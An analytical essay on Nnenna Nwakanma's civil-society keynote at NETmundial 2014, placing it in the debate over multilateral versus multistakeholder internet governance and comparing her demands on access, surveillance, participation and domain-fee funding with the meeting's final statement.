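# Nnenna Nwakanma's NETmundial 2014 speech and arguments for multistakeholder internet governance

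## Who should govern the internet: the dispute before 2014 and Nwakanma's place in it

Nnenna Nwakanma is a Nigerian digital policy advocate based in Côte d'Ivoire. She spoke at the opening of NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance that Brazil hosted in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. She represented civil society, meaning non-governmental, non-commercial groups and their representatives. The meeting took up a dispute, by then about ten years old, over whether states should settle the rules of the internet among themselves or share the work with companies, engineers, academics and civil society. Nwakanma favours sharing the work, but has also complained, at times in the same speech, about how supporters of that arrangement practise it.

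Internet governance is the making of the rules, standards and policies that shape how the internet works and how people use it. In the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), states counted the internet's names and addresses as part of the subject, along with security, reliability and affordability. The agenda came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005.

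### One decision under two models

In multilateral governance, states make the decisions, and everyone else can at most observe or advise. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society, and technical and academic experts all take part, either in deciding or only in deliberating. The second case causes a lot of confusion because a forum can be fully multistakeholder without making any decisions.

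At the start of 2014, three organisations were involved in any decision to add a new ending, such as .com or .br, to the internet's root zone file, the master list of all such endings. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, kept the central registries under a contract with the US government, work known as the IANA functions. The company Verisign did related work under a separate agreement. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, administered changes to the file. One government therefore oversaw the list, an arrangement that fitted neither model. Members of Best Bits, a civil society coalition, noted in 2014 that this oversight had troubled governments and others for more than a decade, even though the US role was not very "hands-on".

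Under a multilateral arrangement, a body of states would replace the NTIA. Brazil and the United States would each have a seat, and ICANN, Verisign and users' groups could offer advice that the states could ignore. Under a multistakeholder arrangement, governments would share oversight of the list with the engineers who write internet standards, the registries that hand out addresses, the companies that run domains, and civil society. Governments could not make decisions alone.

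The Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Ceremony* (2013), the transcript of a UN meeting in Bali that October, records both concerns. Neelie Kroes, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said that governments had a responsibility to represent public policy concerns, and that too many countries felt unable to shape decisions that deeply affected them. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive, granted that governments were central but said they could not govern the internet alone. Kroes, too, wanted a multistakeholder model. Hardly anyone on stage proposed excluding another group, but the question of who makes the final decision when the groups disagree remained open. The text from Tunis is awkward for Nwakanma's side on that question.

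### A forum that cannot bind anyone

The Tunis Agenda gave civil society less power than governments over the internet. In paragraph 35, states reserved authority over internet public policy to themselves as a sovereign right. They recognized an important role for companies in technical and economic matters, and one for civil society "especially at community level". In paragraph 69, they called for "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments carry out their international policy roles on an equal footing with one another but would not involve them in day-to-day technical operations.

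Civil society got a place to talk. In paragraph 72, the states asked the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF) by the second quarter of 2006 for policy dialogue among all stakeholders. They gave it twelve tasks, mostly discussing, advising or sharing good practice. Several bear directly on what Nwakanma later said. The forum is to advise on making the internet more available and affordable in the developing world, and to strengthen stakeholders' role in governance, particularly for those from developing countries. It is also to continually "promote and assess" the application of the WSIS principles in governance processes. It may make recommendations where appropriate, but under paragraph 77 it has no oversight function, does not replace any existing institution and cannot bind anyone.

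BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* interprets the forum's weakness as deliberate, since the limits protected the powers of existing bodies and spared an open forum the burdens of coercive decision-making. Joseph Alhadeff, who spoke for business in Bali, considered it an advantage that no negotiated text constrained the conversation. He had a point, since delegates drafting a binding text weigh every word. But without such a text, a minister can applaud a complaint and have no duty to act on it. The UN General Assembly nevertheless kept the forum going and made it permanent in 2025.

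### From the Snowden disclosures to São Paulo

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Brazilian television used them to report spying on the president's phone calls, on embassies and on the state oil company, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian President Calls for Global Respect of Net Neutrality at the UN* (2013). President Dilma Rousseff raised the matter at the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2013. According to the UN's summary of her speech, she called the interception a breach of international law, demanded explanations and apologies from the United States, and proposed a "civilian multilateral framework" for the governance and use of the internet.

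The word "multilateral" alarmed some listeners. In *Dilma Rousseff speech at the United Nations General Assembly*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, Samuels (2013) took it as shorthand for a treaty organisation. That was a fair reading, but not the only one, since states in Tunis had described the IGF itself as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", and Rousseff's principles left room for society to participate. Civil society organisations from several continents sent Rousseff a letter of support, which Kovacs (2013) published as *Letter from international civil society organisations to President Dilma Rousseff*. Within a month, at least the Brazilian government's vocabulary had changed. In Bali, the communications minister, Paulo Bernardo Silva, repeated the multilateral principle but added that the president had just tweeted in favour of a multistakeholder model. Silva said that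 if asked to name a model on the spot, he would have no finished answer.

Brazil was also pursuing remedies of its own. In *Brazil's speech about the Internet at 68th UNGA*, Maciel described plans for a state-run e-mail service, a rule requiring companies such as Google and Facebook to store Brazilians' communications in Brazil, and a cable linking Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Maciel expected the storage rule to do little against espionage.

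The people who run the internet's technical infrastructure had reason to worry about such measures. On 7 October 2013 the heads of ten of their organisations met in Uruguay and issued the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013). They warned against fragmentation of the internet along national lines, objected to pervasive surveillance, and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all stakeholders "on an equal footing". Mueller (2013), in *The core Internet institutions abandon the US Government*, saw this as the start of a break with three decades of US dominance. In paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda, "equal footing" refers to governments' standing with one another. The Montevideo signatories extended the phrase to all stakeholders, and two weeks later in Bali Chehadé attributed this wider meaning to the Tunis Agenda itself.

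On 9 October Rousseff met Chehadé and then announced that Brazil would host a summit in April 2014 (*Brazil to host Internet governance summit next year*, 2013). The organiser was the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), in which government, business and academics work together. CGI.br's *Global Multistakeholder Meeting on the Future of the Internet Governance* (2013) traced the meeting to Rousseff's speech and the Montevideo Statement, and said its purpose was to reach consensus on governance principles and a better institutional framework. The plan put multistakeholder committees in charge of the political groundwork and the agenda. Governments had a separate advisory committee, open to any that wished to contribute.

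The American announcement came later, on 14 March 2014, less than six weeks before the meeting. It gave delegates a concrete transfer of authority to argue over, though it was not what brought NETmundial about. The NTIA said it intended to hand its role to the global multistakeholder community, and asked ICANN to gather a proposal. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, serve the customers of the IANA functions and preserve the internet's openness. The agency would accept no plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place, so the United States had ruled out a multilateral answer before the global discussion began. The handover was completed in 2016.

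### Nwakanma's work before São Paulo

Nwakanma's early public work was in free software, programs whose code anyone may study, change and pass on. She co-founded the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa, which grew out of a 2002 meeting in Addis Ababa. In Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma on the Web in Africa* (2015), she summed up its purpose as "African Development" and said the founders wanted to use information technology to skip stages that richer countries had gone through. In April 2007 she won election to the board of the Open Source Initiative, according to the biography in the Internet Governance Forum's *Nwakanma Nnenna (Ms)*. She also co-founded two African networks concerned with the information society.

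That biography places her in the "Private Sector" stakeholder group, perhaps because she also ran a consultancy whose clients included governments and businesses. This complicates any count of who takes part in internet governance, since the same person can reasonably belong to two groups.

Nwakanma nonetheless had long-standing ties to civil society, and said in *Because I Am Involved* that she has "been around since WSIS". In her São Paulo speech, which the Web Foundation published as *Nnenna Nwakanma delivers keynote speech at opening ceremony of NETmundial* (2014), she said she had spent twelve years in the Internet Governance Caucus, a civil society group. She also helped steer Best Bits, where, according to the Internet Democracy Project's *Best Bits Meeting* (2013), activists from richer and poorer countries present their proposals and try to coordinate. Best Bits met in Bali on 19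 and 20 October 2013, just before the IGF. In its invitation to members, Best Bits (2013) said the surveillance revelations had shattered users' confidence in existing arrangements.

By then Nwakanma worked for the World Wide Web Foundation, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, set up to defend the open web as a public good and a basic right. The Web Foundation (2013) formally welcomed her as its Regional Coordinator for Africa on 1 November. Ten days earlier, she had spoken in Bali to an audience that the foundation put at over 2,000 people from 111 countries.

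### The speech in Bali

Nwakanma spoke for civil society at the opening of the IGF on 22 October 2013 and posted the text on her blog the same day as *Internet Governance Forum opening ceremony speech* (2013). She presented her demands as reminders of principles that everyone present had already accepted. This was a sensible approach because the forum had no power to make decisions, so a speaker could hold participants to their word but could not win a vote.

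Nwakanma's first principle was human rights. She said the governance process seemed to move further from them as it advanced, and that they needed to return to the centre of the forum. Her second principle was multistakeholder participation, and her third was development. The purpose, she said, was to make the internet a tool for fighting poverty and improving health, education and economic well-being. She mentioned nomadic and indigenous people, rural dwellers and the inhabitants of landlocked and island states, among others.

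Nwakanma went further on participation than the other speakers, nearly all of whom, she remarked from the stage, had used the word "multistakeholder". In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, she said it was "not very clear how we are doing on it" and that it might be time to start measuring engagement, its effects and the promises made about it. The written text has "adoption" in place of engagement. She did not propose an indicator, a baseline or a body to do the measuring in either version, so this was more the start of a proposal than a plan. It did have a basis in the forum's mandate, since one of the twelve tasks in paragraph 72 is to assess whether governance processes embody the WSIS principles.

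A quarrel on the civil society mailing lists the day before shows why a measure would have been useful. Michael Gurstein objected to a public endorsement of the IGF. In a message quoted in *Civil Society speaker* (McTim, 2013), he wrote that, by his count, the same half dozen civil society figures had given an overwhelming share of that sector's presentations at the previous forum. One participant's tally is thin evidence, but Christine Arida of the Arab IGF made a similar point in the opening session. She said that people already active at the global level generally start the national and regional forums, and that it was worth studying whether these forums bring in anyone new. Civil society delegates still had a strong reason to stay, writing in the *Joint Statement of Civil Society Delegates to the 2013 Internet Governance Forum* (Digital Rights Foundation, 2013) that no comparable venue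 let them raise concerns directly with leaders from government, business and the technical community. Research of the sort Nwakanma wanted has since appeared, including *From fellow travellers to active drivers* (Estherhuysen, 2025), a case study of African civil society's role and impact in the IGF.

Nwakanma said that a basic broadband plan cost the average African almost two-thirds of a month's income, and that only one person in ten in the world's 49 poorest countries had access to the internet. In the Web Foundation's (2013) reprint of the speech, she also said that 25 netizens and citizen journalists had been killed and 157 netizens imprisoned in the previous year, and that 24 countries had new laws or regulations since May 2012 that could restrict speech or violate privacy. She cited no sources for any of these figures, so they are best taken as figures she used in argument. She also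 did not explain how cost bears on governance, but she called for more remote participation, which is of little use to people who cannot afford to connect.

Nwakanma also asked for an internet that works for people with disabilities. Earlier in the same session, Shadi Abou-Zahra of the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, had mentioned a blind colleague who could not follow the proceedings because the remote system did not work with his screen reader.

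Two of her other requests show her position on who should hold power. She wanted better governance processes at national level, "because that is where home is", and "greater and enhanced cooperation of all stakeholders". In the Tunis Agenda, enhanced cooperation was chiefly a means for governments to exercise their policy roles as equals. Nwakanma applied the term to all stakeholders, whether or not she meant to revise it.

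She was blunter about surveillance. She said the growing threat of unwarranted government surveillance deserved attention, and that justifying its "rash and poorly considered expansion" as protection "must be rejected". She named no country. The US ambassador Danny Sepulveda, who spoke immediately before her, had said that Washington took concerns about the disclosures very seriously, but warned against using them to justify centralised intergovernmental control of the internet. Both defended the multistakeholder model, but Sepulveda worried about what other governments might do with the scandal, while Nwakanma objected to the surveillance itself. She offered no view on ICANN's contract or the root zone. Those she thanked at the end included Brazil, for seeking ways to make the process more participative and inclusive. Six months later she spoke for civil society again, at the meeting Brazil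 had called.

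## The speech of 23 April 2014

On 15 April 2014, eight days before the speech, Nwakanma told two civil society mailing lists that NETmundial's chair, Virgilio Almeida, had written that morning to offer her about eight minutes at the opening ceremony. Her message appears below a reply by Franklin (2014), in *Nnenna to Keynote at Netmundial*. She had told Almeida that she would speak from the perspective of civil society, "which is my Stakeholder Group". Her employer, the Web Foundation, described her as "selected to represent civil society", and the thread suggests that Almeida selected her. The people who replied congratulated her, but none mentioned a nomination or a vote.

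Nwakanma asked the mailing lists what to say so that she wouldn't miss any major issue. Anriette Esterhuysen, then head of the Association for Progressive Communications, suggested reminding the audience that working respectfully with weaker groups takes more than putting on a colourful West African outfit. Esterhuysen also wanted her to raise surveillance and to make clear that the meeting was not only about the IANA transition. Carolina Rossini asked her to mention net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, which Rossini believed the organisers had cut from their draft text. Carlos Afonso replied that the draft still described it in detail, and Rossini asked why it then avoided the name. Later in the thread, Williams (2014) preferred a detailed definition to a popular term open to interpretation. Nwakanma mentioned both surveillance and net neutrality in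 the speech, though she may have meant to include them anyway.

Around 800 people filled the hall on 23 April and at least twice as many followed remotely, according to Mondaq's *Domain Dispatches* (2014). Paulo Bernardo Silva, the communications minister, welcomed them, and Wu Hongbo, a UN under-secretary-general, read a message from Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General. Nwakanma spoke next, followed by Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the internet and a vice-president of Google, for business; Tim Berners-Lee, for the technical community; and President Rousseff. The ceremony was meant to display wide participation, but its base was narrow, since two of the three speakers from outside government and the UN, Nwakanma and Berners-Lee, had ties to the Web Foundation.

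### Access, a commons and a president's words

The speech exists in two versions. The written version, *Address by Nnenna Nwakanma* (Nwakanma, 2014), matches the text the Web Foundation published on the day of the speech. The other is NETmundial's transcript of the ceremony, which the organisers posted with a warning that it was not an authoritative record. The two versions differ in dozens of small ways, a few of which affect the meaning.

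The written version begins, "My name is Nnenna. I come from the Internet." Nwakanma then raised three issues for the meeting's principles, starting with access. She said that as much as two-thirds of the world's population was offline and that about 16% of Africans were connected. She repeated a point she had made in Bali, that hardly one person in ten was connected in the 49 least developed countries. She added that a billion people lived with a disability, 80% of them in developing countries, and that each deserved access to information, libraries, knowledge and an affordable internet.

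In the written text, 31% is the average rate of connection in "less developed countries", but in the transcript it is the rate in "developed countries". The transcript's wording makes little sense, because one-third of all people were online according to Ban's message, and rich countries could hardly have been below the world average. Either Nwakanma or the transcriber dropped the word "less".

The other speakers gave different figures for how many people were offline. Cerf spoke of some 3 billion people online and 4 billion offline, which makes 57% offline, and Berners-Lee said 60%. With a world population of 7 billion, Nwakanma's two-thirds would mean nearly 700 million more people offline than Cerf's count. Ban's message, as transcribed, put the number without access at nearly 1.3 billion, which contradicts its own statement that only a third of people had access. Nwakanma gave no sources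 for her numbers, and her estimate was the highest of the morning, but by every figure except Ban's 1.3 billion, most people were offline.

Nwakanma next addressed social and economic justice. She argued that the right to development had to include social justice because the internet was fast becoming the dominant means of creating wealth. She said "superficial" training for a few people was not enough. She wanted a mechanism that would include as many people and let as many voices be heard as possible, and for this, she said, "we need to start considering the Internet as public commons".

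The transcript has "public comments" where Nwakanma almost certainly said "public commons", an error like its "Web We Want Company" for the Web We Want Campaign. The mistake obscures the boldest economic idea in the speech. A commons is a resource that a community shares and that no single owner may close off. Nwakanma did not say which parts of the internet she meant. Technical standards and the list of domain endings fit the description fairly well, but private companies own many of the cables and most of the large platforms, and treating those as a commons would require regulation or a change of ownership. About an hour later, Rousseff called the internet a shared asset and a heritage of humankind, but she did not discuss ownership either.

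On her third issue, freedom and human rights, Nwakanma quoted a woman she said she greatly respected, who had spoken at the UN the previous September. She read out that without a right to privacy there could be "no true freedom of expression and opinion, and therefore no ...". She then named the woman as Rousseff, who was sitting on the stage, and the hall cheered. Quoting Rousseff flattered her, but it also restated her complaint against the United States as a general rule, which would bind Brazil as much as any other country.

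### A muddled approach

Nwakanma then turned to the roadmap for future governance and raised three more issues: participation, resources and change. She went further on participation than she had in Bali. According to the written text, the multistakeholder approach "is becoming muddled and is losing its meaning". On stage, she softened this slightly to "losing a bit of its meaning". She asked everyone to go back to the drawing board and upgrade the idea if necessary.

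Nwakanma did not define the muddle, but her remedies suggest what she meant. She asked for the engagement of all stakeholders at global, regional and national levels, respect for each one's contribution, and "meaningful participation" by developing countries and under-represented groups. If these were missing, people were using the word "multistakeholder" for meetings that were open in name only. Rousseff made the same complaint that morning, saying that formal openness was not enough and that visible and invisible barriers kept people out. Neither speaker explained how to tell whether participation was meaningful, and Nwakanma did not repeat the suggestion she had made in Bali that someone should measure it.

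### Paying for governance from domain names

She was more concrete about resources at the global, regional and national levels, asking, "Whose resources are we going to commit?" In the written text, she suggested that "maybe" part of the fees people pay for domain names "could be reinvested here". In the hall she said "should" instead of "could", and the audience applauded. The transcript records no applause for her remarks on the muddled approach.

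The IGF relied on voluntary donations and was short of money. IP-Watch's *US State Dept Donates US$350K To UN-Led Internet Governance Forum* (2013) called it "perennially cash-strapped". Cerf, speaking straight after Nwakanma, said the forum needed financial support and a properly staffed secretariat. UNDESA's *United Nations Funds-in-Trust Project Document*, the plan for the secretariat from 2011 to 2015, lists only three key posts, along with short-term consultants.

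Nwakanma gave no figure, and did not say who would collect the money or which body would receive it. The IGF's trust fund makes a reasonable test case. According to IGF's *Multi-Donor Trust Fund Information Session* (2017), donors gave the fund $4.96 million in its second phase, from 2011 through 2016, or about $827,000 a year, and it spent $1,285,000 in 2016. Verisign's *The Domain Name Industry Brief* (2014) counted 276 million registered domain names at the end of March 2014. Dividing the 2016 spending by that number gives the yearly charge per name:

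$1,285,000 ÷ 276,000,000 = $0.0047, or a little under half a cent.

Many of those names earned no fee because, as Verisign noted, names ending in .tk, the code for Tokelau and the second-largest ending in the world, were free. Another 100 million or so belonged to other country codes, such as .de and .uk, so many national registries would have to agree to a levy on them. A more cautious calculation counts only .com and .net, which together had about 128.5 million names.

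| Yearly sum to cover | Names that pay | Charge per name per year |
|---|---|---|
| $827,000 (average gifts, 2011–2016) | 276 million | 0.30 cents |
| $1,285,000 (spending in 2016) | 276 million | 0.47 cents |
| $1,285,000 (spending in 2016) | 128.5 million (.com and .net) | 1.00 cent |

Spending fell to $899,608 in 2017, according to the IGF's accounts. At that level, a charge on all domain names would be about a third of a cent per name. Nwakanma spoke of reinvesting part of the existing fees, so registrants might not have noticed any difference.

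These sums would cover little more than running the secretariat. The trust fund pays for staff, preparatory meetings, training and some travel. The host country pays for the annual meeting, and the UN's regular budget may not cover any of the forum's costs. Nwakanma had also asked about regional and national governance, which would add to the cost, but one cent on every domain name would have raised $2.76 million, more than twice what the fund spent in 2016.

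Governments supplied about 75% of the trust fund's income in its first phase and 42% in its second, and any donor could stop giving. A levy would provide steadier income. The harder objection is that it could give the domain name industry control over the forum, because the forum would depend on the industry's money while discussing its regulation. A rule that fixed the share in advance and gave the payers no say over the agenda would reduce that risk. Nwakanma, who gave the subject only two or three sentences, did not propose one.

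Berners-Lee made a similar suggestion, saying that ICANN could spend its funds on standards, security, accessibility and closing the digital divide. In July 2014 the Internet Society (2014), a non-profit that supports the internet's technical development, announced an association to give the IGF stable funding. By October 2015 it had raised $334,223, according to the association's own report (IGFSA, 2015). ICANN gave $100,000 of that, and domain registries and their regional association gave another $55,300. Atohoun (2026) told an African mailing list, in *ICANN Announces US$ 1 Million Contribution to Support the Internet Governance Forum*, that ICANN's board had approved a one-time contribution of $1 million in June 2026. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* links the gift to the forum's new permanent status. At the 2016 rate of spending,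 the money would last a little over nine months. Some money from the domain name system has therefore reached the forum, but as donations that ICANN and the registries need not repeat.

### From one stakeholder to all of them

Nwakanma's last issue was change. She said the process should move from "one stakeholder hijacking the process" to openness and inclusion, from top officials issuing orders to collaboration, from summary reports to transparency, and from power to accountability. She also wanted dialogue and debate instead of monologues, "Internet for peace" instead of the rhetoric of cyberwar, and digital solidarity instead of cyber threats. She believed these principles would also guide the IANA transition.

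She did not name the hijacker. The US government is the obvious candidate, since she moved on to the IANA transition within a few lines. But the phrase could equally describe a group of states taking over the process through a treaty, or a company doing so through lobbying. In her remark on the transition, she did not say who should take over from the United States.

Nwakanma said her central message was trust. She said civil society had come because it trusted Rousseff, the NETmundial process and Brazil's own multistakeholder arrangements. She congratulated Brazilians on the Marco Civil, a law on internet users' rights that Congress had passed the day before and that Rousseff signed during the ceremony. Rousseff (2014), in *Dilma Rousseff’s Opening Speech*, described the law as guaranteeing net neutrality, protecting privacy against both governments and companies, and requiring a court order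 for the removal of content. Nwakanma's decision to rest her confidence partly on one head of state was in some tension with the objection she had just made to officials issuing orders. On stage she also left out a qualification in her written text, which referred only to "a level of trust" in Rousseff.

Nwakanma's written text said that the collection, processing and interception of communications was destroying this trust; in the spoken version, she said it had already destroyed it. She argued that surveillance undermined the security of the internet and confidence in personal, business and diplomatic communications. The written text concludes, "No to surveillance". It omits the word "unwarranted", which she had used in Bali, and makes no exception for cases such as court-approved wiretaps.

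Carl Bildt, Sweden's foreign minister, disputed this argument later that morning, though he didn't name her. In Mondaq's account, he said that surveillance had nothing to do with how the internet is governed, since regimes can violate people's rights under any arrangement, and that police need some ability to act against crime online. He proposed limits on surveillance, including legality, proportionality and judicial authority. Bildt was right about the mechanics, since a new overseer for the root zone would not have stopped any agency from tapping a cable. But Nwakanma's argument was about trust among the participants. Shared governance requires governments, companies and activists to deal with one another in good faith, which is harder if some of them are spying on the others. Her blanket "no" is much weaker, because it doesn't answer Bildt's point about crime.

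Nwakanma then called NETmundial the World Cup of internet governance. Brazil was to host the football tournament that summer. In her comparison, the stadium stood for infrastructure, enjoying the game for participation, and treating fans without discrimination for net neutrality. Fans should also be free to support any team and wear their own costumes. Knowing the rules and playing by them stood for transparency. She supported Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, and also Brazil when it was not playing an African team, which got a laugh. The comparison illustrates inclusion well, but it has no equivalent of a referee, and her speech offers no procedure for cases in which all the stakeholders have spoken and still disagree.

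She then criticised each group in turn. In the written text, governance is "not just about power and control for governments", nor just service and interest for industry, nor just names and numbers for academics and engineers. For her own side, it should not be just a matter of being "for" or "against". The word "just" implies that each group has a legitimate concern but treats it as the whole subject. In the transcript, the word appears only for industry. The line about governments becomes "not going to be about power and control for governments", which a listener could have taken as a wish to strip governments of authority.

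The rest of the speech does not support that interpretation. Nwakanma said that all stakeholders, which include governments, have "a place, a role, and a contribution". She praised a law that a parliament had passed and a national system that includes officials. She opposed domination by any single group, including her own. Bildt took a similar position. He wanted everyone to have a voice and no interest, whether big business or big government, to take control of the net. Nikolai Nikiforov, Russia's communications minister, took an opposing position that morning, calling for a structure of governments within the UN or the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. His Saudi counterpart said that internet policy was the right of governments.

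Rousseff took a position between them. She saw no conflict between multilateral and multistakeholder governance, and rejected intergovernmental arrangements that exclude everyone else and multistakeholder ones overseen by only one or a few states. But she also said states had primary responsibility for dealing with cybercrime, cyberattacks and breaches of rights. Nwakanma did not divide responsibilities among groups in this way, which made her speech easier for most of the audience to applaud but less useful to anyone drafting rules.

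She closed by asking for humility. She said stakeholders could be so "drowned" in their own voices that they missed what others were saying, and that they should talk to each other and "not at each other". Because the next day was Girls in ICT Day, she urged women to seize the internet and paid tribute to more than a dozen by name, including Franklin, Esterhuysen and Rossini from the mailing lists. She also thanked the men who worked for an open internet. She finished by thanking "someone called Edward, Edward Snowden", and the hall cheered.

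### First reactions

Rousseff acknowledged Nwakanma from the stage within the hour. She thanked the earlier speakers for pronouncing "bom dia" (good morning) perfectly, singled out "our dear representative from Africa, Nnenna Nwakanma", and through her greeted all women active on the web. The greeting was a warm courtesy, but Rousseff identified Nwakanma by continent and did not mention civil society or respond to any of her proposals.

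Activists and specialists had more to say about the speech. On the mailing list of DFRI, a Swedish digital rights group, a member signing as Erik (2014) reported proposing that the board endorse it. IFLA's *Libraries on the agenda at NETmundial* (2014), published the next day by the international federation of library associations, called it an "inspiring keynote" and used it to argue for libraries as places of access, which Nwakanma had mentioned briefly. Mondaq's column of 25 April called it "perhaps the most stirring speech" of the opening and took her remarks on change as "fairly outspoken criticism" of the status quo.

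The strongest praise came on 28 April from Afnic, France's domain name registry. Its *Lessons Learnt from NETmundial* (2014) named the adoption of the final statement and "especially" Nwakanma's speech as the meeting's two highlights, and said the speech had brightened "a very long opening ceremony". All of these writers were broadly sympathetic to her cause, so their praise is better evidence of how well she spoke than of whether she persuaded any opponents. None of them discussed her proposal on domain name fees, even though Afnic collects such fees.

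## What NETmundial agreed and how its method was judged

NETmundial closed on the evening of 24 April 2014 with a set of principles and a roadmap, both non-binding. Many participants rated the drafting process more highly than the text.

### How the participants wrote the statement

*Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016) reconstructs the procedure from committee records, a survey and interviews. The three wrote for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), and Nwakanma had thanked each of them by name in her speech, so they were insiders, but they criticised the process freely.

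Anyone could send in a written contribution between 14 February and 8 March. The organisers received 188 from 46 countries, according to NETmundial's closing press release (2014). An executive committee with members from every stakeholder group then wrote a draft. The committee kept a paragraph only if all its members could accept it and expected the full meeting to accept it too, but it never published that rule.

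The draft went online on 15 April, and the public had a week to comment. In its report on the consultation, NETmundial (2014) counted 1,370 comments, including 584 from contributors who identified themselves as civil society, 342 as private sector and 147 as government. Nobody checked these labels. The comments came from only 280 contributors, who wrote an average of about five each. The secretariat summarised the comments in 14 hours, which left the committee one day to consider them before the opening.

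In São Paulo the organisers set up four microphones: one for governments and international organisations, one for business, one for civil society, and one for engineers and academics. The floor passed from one microphone to the next, and remote participants had a turn in each round. Every speaker had two minutes, and ministers had to queue like anyone else. But the working sessions took up only eight hours of the two days, enough for at most 240 two-minute turns, and governments had 26 of the 31 speaking slots at the opening.

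After the day's sessions, small drafting groups revised the text on a screen in front of observers, who were supposed to keep silent. The rule broke down when one drafter consulted observers from his own stakeholder group and the chairs let other groups' observers speak too. Remote participants could not follow the drafting.

A high-level committee, 12 of whose 27 members represented states, reviewed the text last. According to Brown and colleagues, the US government got text on mass surveillance deleted at this stage, and France changed the wording on the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. Brazil added a reference to stakeholders' "respective roles and responsibilities". ICANN softened a passage on separating the IANA functions from its own policy work. The public could not comment on these changes, and 58% of the people surveyed would have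 liked a second round of comments.

Attendance figures vary. In the transcript of NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), Almeida mentions more than 900 participants, 19% of them from governments, but the shares he lists add up to only 82%. In June he presented a more complete count of 1,229 participants from 97 countries, with 38.5% from governments, 18.1% from civil society and 14.4% from business. Governments therefore sent about 473 representatives, more than twice as many as any other group. The press release gives a total of 1,480 because it includes remote participants. None of these sources gives the number of governments represented, and some of the 97 countries may have sent no officials.

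### The speech's demands and the final text

The draft statement appeared eight days before Nwakanma spoke, and many contributors had asked for the same things she did. Similarities between her speech and the final statement are therefore no evidence that she influenced it, but they indicate how much of her programme such a mixed group could accept.

In the final statement (NETmundial, 2014), participants accepted in principle nearly everything Nwakanma had asked for on access. They called for universal, affordable and high-quality access, and for full access to online resources for people with disabilities, but set no target, date or budget. They did not call the internet a commons, describing it instead as "a global resource which should be managed in the public interest", a phrase that does not address ownership. APC would have preferred "public good", and quoted Nwakanma's passage on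 the commons when it regretted how little the statement contained about social justice.

Participants affirmed a right to privacy, including protection from "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and asked for a review of surveillance laws and practices. They agreed that mass and arbitrary surveillance undermines trust in the internet and in its governance, as Nwakanma had argued, but they did not adopt her conclusion, "No to surveillance", in any form. At the last minute, governments removed the sentence describing mass surveillance as "fundamentally inconsistent with the right to privacy", as quoted by APC. Without that sentence, a government can run a mass surveillance programme and argue that it is lawful, so the result is closer to Bildt's position than to Nwakanma's. Marques (2014), in *NETmundial*, reported that Brazil's communications minister had wanted a firmer condemnation and said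 the United States was uncomfortable with it "for obvious reasons".

Net neutrality was the clearest postponement. Brazil gave way despite its new Marco Civil, and Marques attributes the delay to the US private sector. Rossini had noted that the term was missing from the draft. It appeared in the final text, but only on a list of points for further discussion. The audience at the ceremony did not hear the full entry, because the secretariat added an explanatory passage on 25 April. The secretariat said that the high-level committee had approved the passage but that there had been no time to insert it before the ceremony.

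The statement matches the speech most closely on participation. Participants conceded that decisions "are sometimes taken without the meaningful participation of all stakeholders", and asked for national multistakeholder bodies and support for newcomers from developing countries. They also wanted each group to choose its representatives openly and democratically. NETmundial itself had not met that standard, since most survey respondents had played no part in choosing their representatives. Participants left net neutrality for later, along with indicators of how well institutions apply the principles, which were much like the measurement Nwakanma had proposed in Bali.

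Her funding proposal was less successful. Participants agreed that the IGF needed "guaranteed stable and predictable funding" and a broader base of donors, but did not mention domain name fees, which left the forum relying on donations.

The NETmundial participants welcomed the US announcement of the IANA transition, asked for a process open to people outside ICANN's community, and hoped it would be finished by September 2015. Like Nwakanma, they did not say who should take over from the United States.

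### Objections after the applause

Almeida asked the hall to accept the document by acclamation, and the audience stood and cheered. He did not call on those who had asked to object until afterward, when they could no longer change anything.

Russia's delegate said his country would not consider implementing such principles. He complained that nobody had explained how the organisers chose the drafting committee or selected comments, that rules had changed during the meeting, and that the drafters had ignored all of Russia's suggestions. He also thought the text would erode sovereignty and favour the countries that host the internet's main nodes. Brown and colleagues, who had no sympathy for intergovernmental control, found similar faults with the procedure, so those complaints deserve attention even from people who reject his other objections.

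India was more conciliatory. Intellectual Property Watch's *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than Rough Consensus* (2014) identifies its speaker as Vinay Kwatra of the foreign ministry. The speaker called the meeting a great learning experience, but said he had received the revised text only "a little while ago", had to consult at home, and had no mandate to endorse it. He would have preferred a chairman's summary. India had some part in the drafting through its seat on the high-level committee, but the committee met only hours before the close, which gave officials in New Delhi little time to consider the text.

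Cuba wanted the discussion moved to the United Nations and objected to the treatment of states' role in public policy. Its delegate also said that the text mentioned neither the WSIS agreements nor the right to development, but it mentions both. He may have prepared his remarks from an earlier version.

Niels ten Oever of Article 19, a free expression group, then spoke for several civil society organisations. They were disappointed about net neutrality and surveillance, and felt the text had not moved far enough beyond the status quo on rights or the balance of power among stakeholders. SFLC.in's *Civil Society Closing Statement At NETmundial 2014* lists EFF, an American digital rights group, and the Just Net Coalition among the endorsers. Stephanie Perrin, who had represented civil society on the high-level committee, agreed with the criticism but pointed out that others in the room "wouldn't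 be too keen on our suggestions", and promised that civil society would not quit.

Christoph Steck, for business, and David Martinon, for France, both called the outcome text a very good document. In NTIA's *Official Statement by the USG Delegation to NETmundial* (2014), the US delegation congratulated Brazil on a success. France and the United States had each obtained a late change to the text, which may have made them view it more favorably.

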